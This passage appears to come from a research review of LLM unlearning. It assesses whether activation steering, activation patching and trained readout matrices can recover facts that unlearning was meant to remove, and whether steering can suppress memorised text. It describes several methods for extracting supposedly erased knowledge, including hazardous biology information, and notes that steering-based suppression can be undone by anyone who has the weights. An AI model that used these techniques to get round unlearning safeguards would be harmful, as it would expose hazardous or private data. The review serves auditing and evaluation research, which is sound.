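On the Harry Potter questions, the AUC was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering, so steering closed about three quarters of the gap. The researchers had chosen questions that Llama 2 answers easily, so the unlearned model's wrong answers are unlikely to reflect gaps in what it originally knew. The unlearned model's score of 0.75 shows that it was leaking some information even without steering.

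Steering the model edited with ROME made the answer probabilities more even, which is puzzling. ROME ties the false answer to one particular name, so the difference in activations between the real question and its anonymised versions should favour that answer, and adding the difference should make it more likely. A vector that merely disrupts the computation could also even out the probabilities, and Seyitoğlu and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

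### Why steering worked only for Harry Potter

Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that the breadth of the topic explains the difference. A model's training data includes books, scripts, articles and blog posts about Harry Potter, which link him to his best friend in many ways. Unlearning has to remove all these links, and steering towards the franchise may restore enough of them to recover the answer. A fictitious author's birthplace may appear in only one training sentence, so steering towards the author would have few links to restore.

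This is plausible, but the three experiments also differ in the model and the unlearning method. To make the Harry Potter model in 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich replaced the franchise's distinctive terms with generic ones and trained the model towards its predictions for the generic text. The steering vector is the difference between the model's activations on a question with the real names and on the same question with substitutes, so it may reverse that training. If so, it would work well on this model whether the topic was broad or narrow. Applying one unlearning method to a broad and a narrow topic in the same model would help distinguish between the explanations.

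On TOFU, the amount of knowledge left after unlearning varies widely by method. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared eight unlearning methods on the same TOFU facts and 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in a model that never learned it. The selected version of each method scored between 0.25 and 0.87. Breadth cannot explain these differences, because every method was tested on the same facts.

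Incomplete unlearning is another possible explanation. The Harry Potter model leaked answers before steering, and steering may only have increased the leakage. The result would still show that the model had retained information, but not that steering can recover facts from a model that no longer leaks them.

### Answers a model can guess

A model may also give the right answer without having retained it. Two of the ROME examples are questions about the native language of a person with a Korean name and the citizenship of a person with a Finnish name. The true answers were among the most likely tokens, but Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute this to the names. Their steering method amplifies the effect of the names, so it could also amplify guesses based on them.

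Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, show that a model can correctly predict many of the tokens in an answer without having been trained on the facts. They finetuned one Llama 3.1 8B model on all of TOFU and another on everything except the authors to be forgotten. Given a question and the correct answer up to some point, the second model predicted the next token correctly 61 percent of the time. Many of these tokens are presumably ordinary words that follow from the sentence so far. Lee and colleagues avoid much of this problem by scoring only the names, titles and other specific details in an answer.

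A rise in correct answers under steering is evidence that an unlearned model retained the facts only if a model that never learned them does not show the same rise. Suppose steering raises the share of correct answers from 5 to 20 percent in the unlearned model and from 4 to 18 percent in the model that never learned the facts. Nearly all of the unlearned model's gain could then come from guessing.

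Steering worked for Harry Potter, but this control is missing there because nobody has a version of Llama 2 trained without text about him. The control is easy to make for TOFU, which describes invented authors, but steering failed on it. Guessing is still unlikely to explain the whole Harry Potter result, because a model might guess that a wizard carries a wand but would hardly guess the name of his owl.

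### Other tests on activations

Kim and colleagues also transferred activations between the two models. While the model without the facts processed a question, they replaced its activation at the last position in one layer with the activation from the model that had learned them. It then predicted all the answer tokens correctly, though the layer from which this worked varied widely between tokens. A single activation vector can thus make a model predict the next token of an answer it never learned, so it matters which model a steering vector comes from.

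Lee and colleagues make the opposite replacement. They start with a model that knows the facts and replace its activations in one layer, at the positions where it predicts the answer, with those of another model. They then measure how much the log probability of the answer falls. If the fall is D₀ with activations from a model that never learned the facts, and D with activations from the unlearned model, the share erased at that layer is

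D / D₀, limited to the range from 0 to 1

For one answer, "historical fiction", D₀ was 1.299 and D was 0.299 at layer 13, so unlearning had erased only 23 percent there, while Logit Lens wrongly indicated complete erasure. Over all layers, the scores were 0.21 with the replacement method and 0.80 with Logit Lens. Unlearning had apparently changed how the model represented the answer, and Logit Lens could no longer decode it.

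The researchers tested the measure on 30 models that had trained on the facts and 30 that had not. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for Logit Lens. The measure requires a model that still knows the facts. Without the never-trained model, the ranking of 150 unlearned models stayed almost the same, but the scores no longer had a fixed upper end.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) gives a mathematical reason why output tests can miss retained knowledge. The model computes its logits as WR + b, where R is the final activation vector. If moving R along some direction v raises every logit by the same amount, softmax gives the same probabilities as before, so anything the model encodes along v has no effect on its output.

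They then trained a new output matrix for each layer to predict the forgotten answers from the unlearned model's activations, using 80 percent of the questions for training and the rest for testing. These matrices recovered substantial information about fictitious authors, news articles and hazardous biology, often from models whose ordinary output seemed safe. For one question about a news article, three unlearned models gave the wrong year, but the correct year could be read from their activations at layer 28.

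This suggests that steering's failure on TOFU doesn't mean the facts were gone. But the training may have put some of the facts into the new matrix. For the TOFU model, the matrix contains about 263 million numbers, and the training and test questions come from the same set of 400 questions about 20 authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no results for a model that never learned the facts, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovered information the unlearned models had retained.

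*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the Activation Difference Lens because its steering vectors are differences between two models, an auxiliary unlearned model and a finetuned one. Subtracting such a vector from the activations of another unlearned model recovered a substantial amount of the forgotten information. This worked even when the vector came from questions about material the model was supposed to keep, so the vector is unlikely to have contained the forgotten answers. Using noise instead recovered much less. However, the reported figures are for the steering strength that recovers the most, and finding that strength requires knowing the answers.

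*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) applies four recovery tests to unlearned models, including the question-by-question method of Seyitoğlu and colleagues. The paper's AUC compares steered with unsteered answers, so 0.5 means steering had no effect, and the scores are not comparable with the 0.92 for Harry Potter.

Activations can also show that a model has undergone unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), a classifier detected unlearning much more accurately from activations just before the logits than from the model's answers. Detecting unlearning could give an auditor a reason to look further, but it isn't evidence that the model still contains the forgotten facts.

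### Steering to reduce memorised output

Steering can also make a model repeat less of its training data. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels while steering it with randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features. At high strengths, the answers overlapped much less with the real openings. No particular feature was responsible, so the most likely explanation is that strong steering disrupts recall in general.

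Steering also disrupted other text. Perplexity, measured with GPT-2, was on average 1.9 times as high as without steering, and the damage was greater when the researchers steered an early layer. Steering one feature related to cats made the model answer the request for the opening of *Harry Potter* with remarks about the word "meow".

The same disruption could make it harder to recover finetuning data verbatim, so a lack of long copied passages in strongly steered text is weak evidence that the model has not memorised any.

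*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) limits the damage by steering only at some tokens. It compares each token's probability under the model with its probability under a reference model that has seen less of the same data. In a sentence that gives someone's phone number, both models may assign a high probability to the word "is", but only the model that memorised the sentence will assign a high probability to the digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10 percent of tokens accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the total advantage over the reference model.

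From such tokens, the researchers compute a direction u for detecting memorisation and a direction v for correcting it. With one pair of directions, the rule during generation is

h′ = h − β(u · h)v if |u · h| > ε, and h′ = h otherwise

Here β is the strength of the correction and ε the threshold. The reference model is no longer needed at this stage.

On Pythia 6.9B, this reduced the share of test sequences that the model completed word for word from 89 to 7 percent, but perplexity on other text rose considerably, from 19.5 to 29.2. In small test models, steering at every token suppressed memorised text as well as steering only above the threshold, but perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points higher.

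The method's effect also depended on how often a text appeared in training. In a finetuned Qwen model, it cut the reproduction of personal records from 77 to 1 percent when the training data contained three copies of each record, but only from 100 to 84 percent when it contained eight.

Neither Suri and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues change the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the steering and get the memorised text back.
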